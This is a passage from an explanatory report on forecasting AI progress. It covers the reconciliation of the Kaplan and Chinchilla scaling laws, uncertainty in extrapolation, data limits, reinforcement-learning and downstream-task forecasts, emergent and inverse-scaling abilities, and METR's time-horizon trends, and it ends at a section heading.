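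Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to a choice about counting. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which store a set of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, because the trends looked cleaner without them. Pearce and Song estimated that

total parameters = N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

where N now excludes embeddings. For a model with N of one billion, embeddings are under 5% of the total. For one with N of one million, they are 83%.

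Suppose the best use of 100 times more compute is to train a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much data. If the model starts with one million non-embedding parameters, a tenfold rise in total parameters is a 41-fold rise in non-embedding ones. A researcher who leaves out embeddings would record 41-fold growth in size and 410-fold growth in compute, and calculate an exponent of ln 41/ln 410, or 0.62, instead of 0.5. Pearce and Song's full calculation also allows the best split between parameters and data to change with how researchers count compute. They simulated 20 models covering the range of sizes in the 2020 study, with losses taken from the Chinchilla formula, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five very small models and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted embeddings and 0.74 when they did not.

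In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 setup and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs and models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They aimed to reproduce the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured before an adjustment lowered it to 0.73. The last column of the table is calculated from Porian and colleagues' exponents on one of two datasets.

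| Change to the setup | Exponent | Growth in best model size for 100 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (reproduction of 2020) | 0.84 | × 47 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.71 | × 26 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | × 16 |
| Match the step-size schedule to each run | 0.57 | × 14 |
| Tune the training settings for each model size | 0.50 | × 10 |

The final layer turns a model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates compute by about 10% for the larger models but 90% for the smallest. The warm-up is an opening phase in which the step size gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues had used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the best total length of training for many small models. They had also adjusted the parameters only once every half a million tokens, so small models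 received only a few hundred adjustments. The last row of the table uses a constant step size, so Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent does not require the schedule they recommended, although that schedule does lower the loss.

Each of these problems hurt small models most and faded as models grew, so they did not show up in the quality of the fit. In the reproduction of the 2020 setup, a straight line with the wrong exponent still had an R² of 0.999.

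### What the corrections left standing

The correction changed the recommended split between model size and training data, but loss still fell smoothly with scale. This is a revised slope, caused by measurement error rather than a change in the technology. Kaplan and colleagues' mistake was hard to notice partly because, for a given amount of compute, loss rises only slightly when the split is somewhat off. Developers who followed their advice still saw loss fall steadily as they used more compute, only more slowly than it could have.

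The two studies also reported different exponents for loss against compute, 0.057 in 2020 and 0.155 to 0.178 from the Chinchilla data, but the first is for total loss and the second is for the excess above a floor. When Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla law to simulate small models and fitted a formula without a floor to the results, they got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069. The two formulas are nearly indistinguishable over the range of the 2020 study. Far beyond that range, the formula without a floor predicts steady proportional gains, while the one with a floor predicts that gains will fade.

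The smoothness also depends on careful tuning. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor extrapolated well from their tuned runs but poorly from their untuned ones. They used the fit to the tuned runs to train one larger model, which landed on the predicted trend. A laboratory that tunes its small models badly and its large ones well could see a bend caused by its own methods.

Averaging loss across different kinds of text also smooths the curve. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models and found that the gaps in loss between kinds of text changed in different ways as compute grew, even though the average followed a clean trend. Performance on individual tasks varies even more. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that it improves steadily with scale on some tasks but plateaus or gets worse on others.

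### Equally good fits, different forecasts

Even with sound data, versions of the formula that fit equally well may give very different forecasts. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. For each set, they looked for versions of the formula that fitted at least as well as the standard method's fit, and extrapolated them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

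Some of that spread comes from poor searching for the best fit, because the standard method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. Better searching does not remove the problem, because on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold in their estimates of the compute needed.

The main reason is that a high floor with a steep slope passes through nearly the same points as a low floor with a shallow slope, and the two curves separate only at larger scales. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how uncertainty about the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance beyond the test runs and estimating the floor adds more uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs has a similar term for error in the slope.

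Loss changes so slowly with compute that when a paper reports an error of a percent or two in loss, the equivalent error in compute can be large. At Chinchilla's scale, a 1% error in loss is equivalent to roughly a twofold error in compute.

The choice of formula also affects forecast accuracy. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits the Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicts the larger ones. The average error is 1.34% with a power law and 0.79% with a surface that can curve on logarithmic axes. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan and colleagues' way of linking model size and data. On one set of runs, the combined formula cut the error within the fitted range by almost half, but the error far outside it by only 6%. When fitted to a different selection of runs, it cut the error far outside the fitted range by 84%. A better fit to the available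 runs therefore doesn't reliably show which formula will forecast better.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies systematic biases in the method that uses parabolas to find the best model size. A parabola is symmetric, but the curve given by the loss formula is symmetric only when α equals β. Otherwise the parabola's lowest point can sit to one side of the true minimum, and the error can grow with extrapolation. Testing sizes that are not centred on the best one causes a similar bias.

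### Forecasts made before training

Forecasting a result in advance is a harder test than predicting one already known, because nobody can adjust the formula afterwards. The open research project Marin published such a forecast for its Delphi series of models. The model description *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* reports that the forecast for the largest run was within 0.2% of the final loss. That run used 10²³ operations, 300 times more compute than the fit.

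Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, 300 times more compute would lower the loss from about 2.42 to 2.03, so an error of 0.2% is about a hundredth of the change that Marin had to predict. The ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei describe does not mean every long extrapolation will fail.

Marin later forecast a loss of 2.252 for a second run that used the same compute but a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the final loss was lower than forecast.

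The same form of law has worked outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits it to models of particle-physics data and predicts five later runs with up to 113 times more compute. The largest error was 0.66%. Other extrapolations have been much less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and applies it to models 2 to 20 times larger. The paper says the law transfers cleanly, but the typical error was about 8%, compared with 5% on the runs used for the fit.

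These successes have two limits. Marin's largest runs used about a sixth of the compute that DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, so they do not test the law at the scale of today's leading models. Researchers also generally keep the model design, data mixture and training method consistent from small runs to large ones. A better method starts a new curve, so a forecast from the old one will underestimate progress.

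### Power laws that bend

In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Caballero and colleagues allow the slope to change. With one break, their formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of performance, x is the scale, and a is the limit. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the slope of y − a on logarithmic axes is −c₀. Far above d, the slope becomes −(c₀ + c₁), so improvement speeds up after the break if c₁ is positive and slows down if it is negative. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and each additional break adds another bracket.

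The formula extends the hinged line that Smith and colleagues fitted to lamp prices. Caballero and colleagues report that it extrapolates accurately and usually needs only a few breaks, but they acknowledge that with enough segments it can fit any smooth curve.

The formula can fail as a forecasting tool because a sharp break may leave almost no trace beforehand. If f is 0.1 and c₁ is 1, a run at half the scale of the break differs from the old trend by about 0.01%, far less than the usual noise between runs. Fitting the formula only to smaller runs could not reveal the break. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues for predicting a range of curves instead of a single one, because such extrapolations are inherently uncertain.

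### When new text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten trillion parameters would need 200 trillion tokens, and developers who lack enough text have to repeat what they have. Muennighoff and colleagues studied the effect in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They replaced D with an effective number of tokens,

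D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−r/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of times the model sees them again, and R* sets how quickly repetition loses its value. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out, D′ can never exceed (1 + R*)·U.

If R* is 15, going through the data four times is worth 3.7 times as much as going through it once, which is almost as good as new text. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and endless repetition is worth 16 times as much. With one trillion unique tokens, the lowest loss the refitted Chinchilla formula could predict would then be about 1.85 instead of 1.82, however large the model.

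A forecaster who extends the original formula past this point will expect too much progress, even if the formula was right about fresh data. The limit depends on how developers prepare their data as well as on how much text exists. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding computer code to the text could double the useful data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* extends the approach to paraphrased text. *InfoLaw* (2026) accounts for data quality as well as repetition, and predicts the loss of models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%.

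### Reinforcement learning and answering-time compute

After learning to predict text, many models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. Progress here usually means a higher pass rate, the share of problems solved, which cannot exceed 100%. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) therefore fits an S-curve:

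R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has been achieved, and B sets the steepness. The researchers measured pass rates on 1,000 problems held out from training and found this curve more stable than a power law. The project used more than 400,000 processor hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). A larger model matched a smaller one's final performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so a ceiling estimated for one model does not apply to another.

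*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. Both fit with an average R² above 0.99. Extrapolations were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but more erratic in coding and planning. The table shows why such a short extrapolation cannot distinguish between the two. It uses an invented S-curve that rises from 20% to 70% with B at 1, and a straight line that touches it at C_mid.

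| Compute, relative to C_mid | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 53% | 54% |
| 10 | 65% | 74% |
| 100 | 70% | 103% |

The straight line must eventually fail because a pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but the early data do not show when. The S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate for the reason Sandberg and colleagues gave for S-curves in general.

Developers can also spend more compute when a model answers, by letting it reason at greater length or make several attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

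1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 10%, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one right answer to 65%. The user's chance of ending up with a right answer is at most that, because someone or something still has to pick it out. Real attempts also tend to repeat the same mistakes, and more attempts don't help on a problem where p is zero.

Training compute and answering compute can partly substitute for each other. In OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models, o1 needed about three times as many tokens per answer to match o3, which had received about ten times as much reinforcement learning. The Chinchilla formula includes neither the compute used for reinforcement learning nor the compute used to answer. A model can therefore become much more capable while its pretraining loss, and any forecast of that loss, stays the same.

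## From lower loss to success on tasks

Developers and governments want to know what a model will be able to do, but they can't read that directly from a forecast of its loss. Forecasters usually fit a second curve that uses loss to predict the model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with known answers. Chip designers relied on a similar link between smaller transistors and faster clocks until voltages stopped falling.

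### Two curves in a row

For a multiple-choice test, the second curve is often logistic:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the loss, b is the accuracy from guessing, a is the most a model can gain above that, L₀ is the loss at which it has made half that gain, and k sets the steepness of the curve. To forecast a large model's accuracy, an analyst predicts its loss from its training compute and then reads the accuracy off this curve.

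The second step can magnify an error in the first. Around the midpoint, accuracy changes by a·k/4 for each unit of loss. For example, on a test with four options, b is 25% and a is 75%. If k is 10 (an invented value) and the true loss is 2.00, a forecast of 2.02 is only 1% too high, but it makes the predicted accuracy nearly four percentage points too low. The curve is also hard to fit when the small models all score close to guessing, as with other S-curves when the data cover only their start.

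The two-step method also assumes that a model's loss is enough to predict its task scores. This holds fairly well when the training data stay the same. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they had 1.5 billion or 32 billion parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds much the same even when the model's design varies, as long as the data mixture is fixed.

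The link between loss and task success is much weaker across models from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and by their scores on six hard tests. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical orderings. The models had also been trained differently after pretraining, which can change their reasoning and their fit to web text separately.

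### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

Accuracy can fall even as a model gives the right answer a higher probability. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong option 5%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the right option 20% and the wrong one 25%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, but it answers incorrectly.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced this problem through five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a model's result followed its training compute, and they repeated the measurement at each stage of the scoring:

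1. The logarithm of the probability of the right answer, among everything the model could write.
2. That probability as a share of the total for the listed options.
3. A mark of 1 if the right option has the highest share, and 0 otherwise.

About 90% of the questions in a school science benchmark had a correlation with compute above 0.75 at the first stage, but only about 40% did at the second. The correlations fell further at the final mark. Most of the drop came from including the wrong options, whose probabilities also shift as models grow. A forecaster would have to predict those shifts too, and the usual scaling laws do not cover them.

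One response is to skip loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy directly to training compute C:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero. Under the formula, Q rises in an S-shaped curve. If each tenfold increase in compute cut −ln Q by a third, a score of 10% would rise to 22%, then 36%, 51%, 63% and 74%.

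They fitted it to their smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. In a separate comparison of methods, the direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average and the two-step methods by 4.4 to 4.7. They attribute the gap to errors that compound from one step to the next. But they left out of the fit any run that scored less than five points above guessing, so the formula is of little use for a task that no small model can do yet. The formula also depends on the training data. When they trained only on general web pages, performance on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

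### How many tasks follow a simple curve

Published successes don't show how often such forecasts work, because researchers may choose tasks that behave well. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and sorted them by how the score changed as loss fell. Only 18 (39%) followed a simple curve that becomes a straight line once the loss is transformed. The other 28 fell into five groups.

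| Pattern | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then rises steeply |

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss, which seems minor, can reverse a conclusion. To compare models trained on different collections of text, researchers have to measure their loss on the same text. The team compared models trained on two collections, C4 and RedPajama. With loss measured on web pages, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With loss measured on program code, the models trained on C4 seemed clearly better at any given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from web pages to code reversed which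 collection looked better. The models and their test scores were the same throughout. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains more code, which lowers a model's loss on code without making it better at conversation.

Lourie and colleagues checked whether the patterns carried over to a second study, by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, which shared ten tasks with the first. They evaluated 200 of the second study's model checkpoints on the same web text. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used more answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

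The BoolQ case suggests that some irregular tasks would look regular with better data. Small tests also add noise. On 300 questions, a model whose true accuracy is 50% will typically score about three points too high or too low, which is enough to hide a modest gain between two models. Averaging over dozens of benchmarks removes much of this noise, but you can't tell from a forecast of the average which abilities a model will have.

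The 39% also reflects how well a curve fitted all the points, not how often forecasts succeeded, because Lourie and colleagues did not hold back the larger models to predict them. Their tasks were well-known benchmarks, which are not a random sample of useful work. They acknowledge that they may have missed biases shared by the two source studies, and they limit their conclusion to "current practice". They point out that training neural networks was once notoriously hard and became routine as researchers learned how, so better methods of measuring and fitting may make these forecasts routine too.

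### Abilities that appear suddenly

The breakthrough pattern has caused the longest argument because it would surprise a forecaster most. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on a set of arithmetic problems stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

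Another example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat guessing with a broadly similar design and about eight times as much compute, so the earlier flat results did not reflect a permanent limit.

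Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has L steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the score counts only answers with every step right. If the steps are independent,

score = p^L

| Success on each step, p | All 10 steps right | All 100 steps right |
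|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 80% | 11% | Almost never |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

When p, the chance of getting each step right, rises from 80% to 95%, the ten-step score rises from about 11% to 60%, even though the model has not changed suddenly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. At a p of 50%, a model solves about one ten-step problem in a thousand, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 problems.

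"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. Scores improved smoothly with model size when they were based on the number of wrong digits instead of whether the whole answer was right. Even under the stricter scoring, the smallest model did better than chance once it was tested on many more problems. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That figure is weaker evidence that scoring causes the jumps if most of the tests use those two rules anyway.

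The argument explains why a curve can look sudden, but the strict score may still be the right one to care about. A ten-line program with one faulty line may not run, and the nine correct lines are then of little use to its user. Even if p changes smoothly, it may not give a good forecast. If an analyst predicts that p will be 95% and the true value is between 93% and 97%, the ten-step score could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. For a small error, the percentage error in the score is about L times the percentage error in p. The analyst also needs to know which steps to measure before any model can complete the task.

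Scoring rules also do not explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already noted that the loss on the right answers improves while the score is still flat, but they could not use this to predict where the score would start to rise. Du and colleagues found that eight of their 12 tasks improved from the start. The other four, two sets of exam questions and two sets of mathematics problems, stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the exams, the threshold remained when they measured the probability of the right answer, which is continuous.

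A third measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, and Du and colleagues argue that a lower score need not mean the model is better at the task. With four options, a model that puts full confidence in one of them at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The second model's score is half as high, although neither does better than chance at picking the right answer. The 2024 study by Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that switching to the Brier score did not restore the predictability lost in multiple-choice scoring.

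Chance in training offers another explanation. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its data. At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters: those that had learned to add numbers longer than the ones they were trained on, and those that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. The clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

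Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, so they cannot show how the chance of learning a skill changes with size. Suppose that chance rises gradually, from 30% at one size to 70% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing the skill appear, a 42% chance of seeing no change and a 9% chance of seeing it disappear.

For a test closer to ordinary language models, Zhao and colleagues took an existing model with 500 million parameters and randomly reset its last layers 80 times, retraining it each time on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the runs again split into two groups. A model three times the size learned the format of the questions every time. Nobody has trained a leading model from scratch dozens of times to see whether its abilities vary similarly, and the cost makes it unlikely that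 anyone will.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. If a jump comes from how the task is scored, forecasters can measure some change before it happens. If there is a true threshold, small models may give no warning on that task, and if success depends on the seed, the best possible forecast is a probability.

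### Tasks that got worse with scale

Models do worse on some tasks as they grow. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find such tasks, with prizes of up to $100,000. They gave the lowest prize to 11 of the 99 submissions, after checking that the decline also appeared in models the contestants could not test. No submission met the criteria for a larger prize.

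In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake. Small models copy it correctly, while larger ones more often fix the mistake, probably because they have learned more strongly what normal sentences look like. Another task redefines π as 462 and asks a question that depends on the new value. McKenzie and colleagues identify three other reasons larger models can do worse: they imitate errors in the training text, solve an easier task that resembles the real one, or follow misleading examples in the prompt.

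Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, retested the first release of the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with scale on four tasks, fell and then recovered on six, and improved throughout on one. They suggest that medium-sized models become good enough to do the easier task instead of the intended one, and that larger models learn to ignore it. With one solved example in the prompt, performance on the remaining four tasks no longer declined with scale.

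Extending the downward trend would therefore have been wrong for seven of the 11 tasks, although performance on several of them recovered so little that PaLM's largest version still did no better than its smallest. Performance can also improve with scale and then get worse, as McKenzie and colleagues found for resistance to prompt injection, in which text given to a model contains instructions that it should ignore.

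Newer models have the same problem. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tests model families with up to 405 billion parameters and finds 115 problems on which the larger models do worse. These make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. Small models will do better on some problems by luck, so this count probably overstates the effect, although the paper reports that the effect recurs within several model families. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructs tasks on which models also become less accurate as they reason for longer.

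The contest was designed to find failures, so we can't use its 11 winners to estimate how common such failures are. But they show that loss can fall, even exactly as forecast, without performance improving on every task.

### Forecasts that worked

The best-known success is OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, published in 2023. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models, trained with as little as a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used it to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The aggregate trend was smooth, though results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

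OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which suits a power law better than the pass rate itself. If a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another 81% of the time, its average pass rate is 41%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 9%. The average pass rate is closer to what a programmer would notice, but a correct forecast of the average logarithm does not determine it.

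Few outsiders can train a series of models for such a forecast, so *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses models that other developers have already released. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a few underlying measures can summarise most of the differences between models. The method relates those measures to performance on a new task. This allows it to combine data from many model families, even though ability increases with compute at a different rate in each.

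A drawback of using public models is that outsiders do not control how developers trained them. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work showing that training models on the test tasks can make performance look more predictable than it is.

Patel and colleagues looked for a measure that would predict task scores better than loss on general text does. They gave a model an expert's written solution and measured how well it predicted each word, giving more weight to certain words, such as rare ones. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step. They used this measure over the first 80,000 steps of one model's training to forecast its scores on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The typical errors averaged 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for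 one from compute.

On HellaSwag, all three curves fitted the early data well, with an R² above 0.9. But the forecast from loss missed by more than nine points, while the forecast from the new measure was within half a point. The new measure gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, though, and on one of the others it missed by about seven points where the forecast from compute was almost exact. All the forecasts were for a single model with 7 billion parameters.

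Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast task scores instead of using a fixed formula. Its training data came from 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, NeuNeu uses the scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens of text to predict the remaining scores.

| | NeuNeu | Logistic curve |
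|---|---|---|
| Average error, in percentage points | 1.99 | 3.56 |
| Chance of picking the better of two runs | 77% | 64% |

Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curve an advantage by supplying the true later loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. But only NeuNeu was given the run's early scores. A version of NeuNeu that used only those scores achieved about 90% of the improvement, so most of the gain came from the flexible method and the early scores, and token-level loss added the rest.

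NeuNeu also gives a range for each prediction, and its 80% ranges contained the true score 77.6% of the time. It did well on 13 tasks left out of its training, and on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although its training data came from models with at most one billion. In every case, its predictions used data from the first fifth of the run. That makes NeuNeu useful for deciding whether to continue training a model, which is a different problem from forecasting the scores of a model that nobody has started to train.

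### What a benchmark score stands for

Even an exact forecast of a benchmark score is only as useful as the benchmark. The score is a proxy for an ability, as revenue was a proxy for the value of a network, and the score and the ability can change independently.

A test score may depend on several skills. To do well on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, a model needs knowledge and must reply with one of the listed options. In the retraining experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the group of runs that scored near 0% had failed to learn the answer format, since guessing randomly among the options would have scored 25%. A jump in the score on such a test may therefore mean only that a model has learned the answer format.

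Errors in a benchmark can also distort a trend. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, and a curve that approaches 100% will eventually predict scores that are too high. Lourie and colleagues had to leave out one task because the testing software contained wrong answers. Scores can also be too high if test questions have leaked into the training data. In a 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues suspected this had happened with one model family whose results were slightly out of line with the rest.

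Most of the evidence on forecasting comes from short questions with fixed answers. Hu and colleagues tested only tasks of that kind, and Patel and colleagues did not test open-ended writing or work in which a model acts over many steps. Krajewski and colleagues included programming and mathematics, and their largest average forecasting error, 5.6 points, was on multi-step word problems. Longer work could be harder to forecast because small errors in estimating p compound over more steps. Models could also succeed more often than p^L suggests, since a model that notices a mistake can correct it.

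## AI capability trends over calendar time

Scaling laws do not give dates, which are mostly what governments and companies want, so forecasters also plot the abilities of the best models against their release dates and extend the line. Such a trend is an unconditional law, like Moore's law. Its slope combines growth in training compute, better algorithms and rising spending, so a forecaster can use it without predicting each one separately. But the line will bend if one of them slows and the others do not make up for it, and past data do not show how soon that might happen.

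### Measuring models in hours of human work

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project called this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

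*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, and the longest take a day or more. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 timed attempts, and a task's length t is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times, and software scored the results.

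For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and β sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50% whatever β is, so h is the time horizon. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds. An hour-long horizon therefore does not mean a model can be trusted with an hour's work. The horizon also measures how long tasks take a person, not how long the model runs.

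Finally, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon h against release date. The horizon doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same pace. They trusted the slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together. Part of the improvement came from models correcting their mistakes. In a sample of failed runs, GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, while OpenAI's later o1 did so in 2 of 32.

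### From seven months to less than four

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was about 196 days in both versions. For recent models, the doubling time depended on the tasks and the starting year.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
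| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Moving the starting year from 2023 to 2024 on the same tasks shortens the doubling time by about a third, while changing the tasks but keeping the starting year shortens it by about a fifth. On the new tasks, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The comparison is imperfect because METR re-estimated fewer than half of the original models.

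Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, with too few tasks that the best models still failed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues therefore added harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

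The faster rate reflects both new models and new tasks, but the models probably matter more. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 109 days, the same as the rate already measured on the original tasks for models released since 2024. The pace increased around 2024, not in 2026, and the seven-month figure averages the faster period with slower years.

Time horizons measured on different task sets are not very consistent. In early 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. A rise from 12 hours to 27 by November would be little more than one doubling in about nine months, far slower than the rate in the November report. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high because the task set was nearly exhausted, or the new tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length.

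The doubling time makes a large difference to forecasts. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings needed from 27 hours is

log₂(167/27) ≈ 2.6

If the 50% time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach one month in September 2027, after about 9.5 months of growth. If it doubles every seven months, that will take about 18 months, until mid-2028. Reaching a one-month horizon at 80% reliability takes two more doublings if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This adds seven months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower one.

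### Objections to the measure

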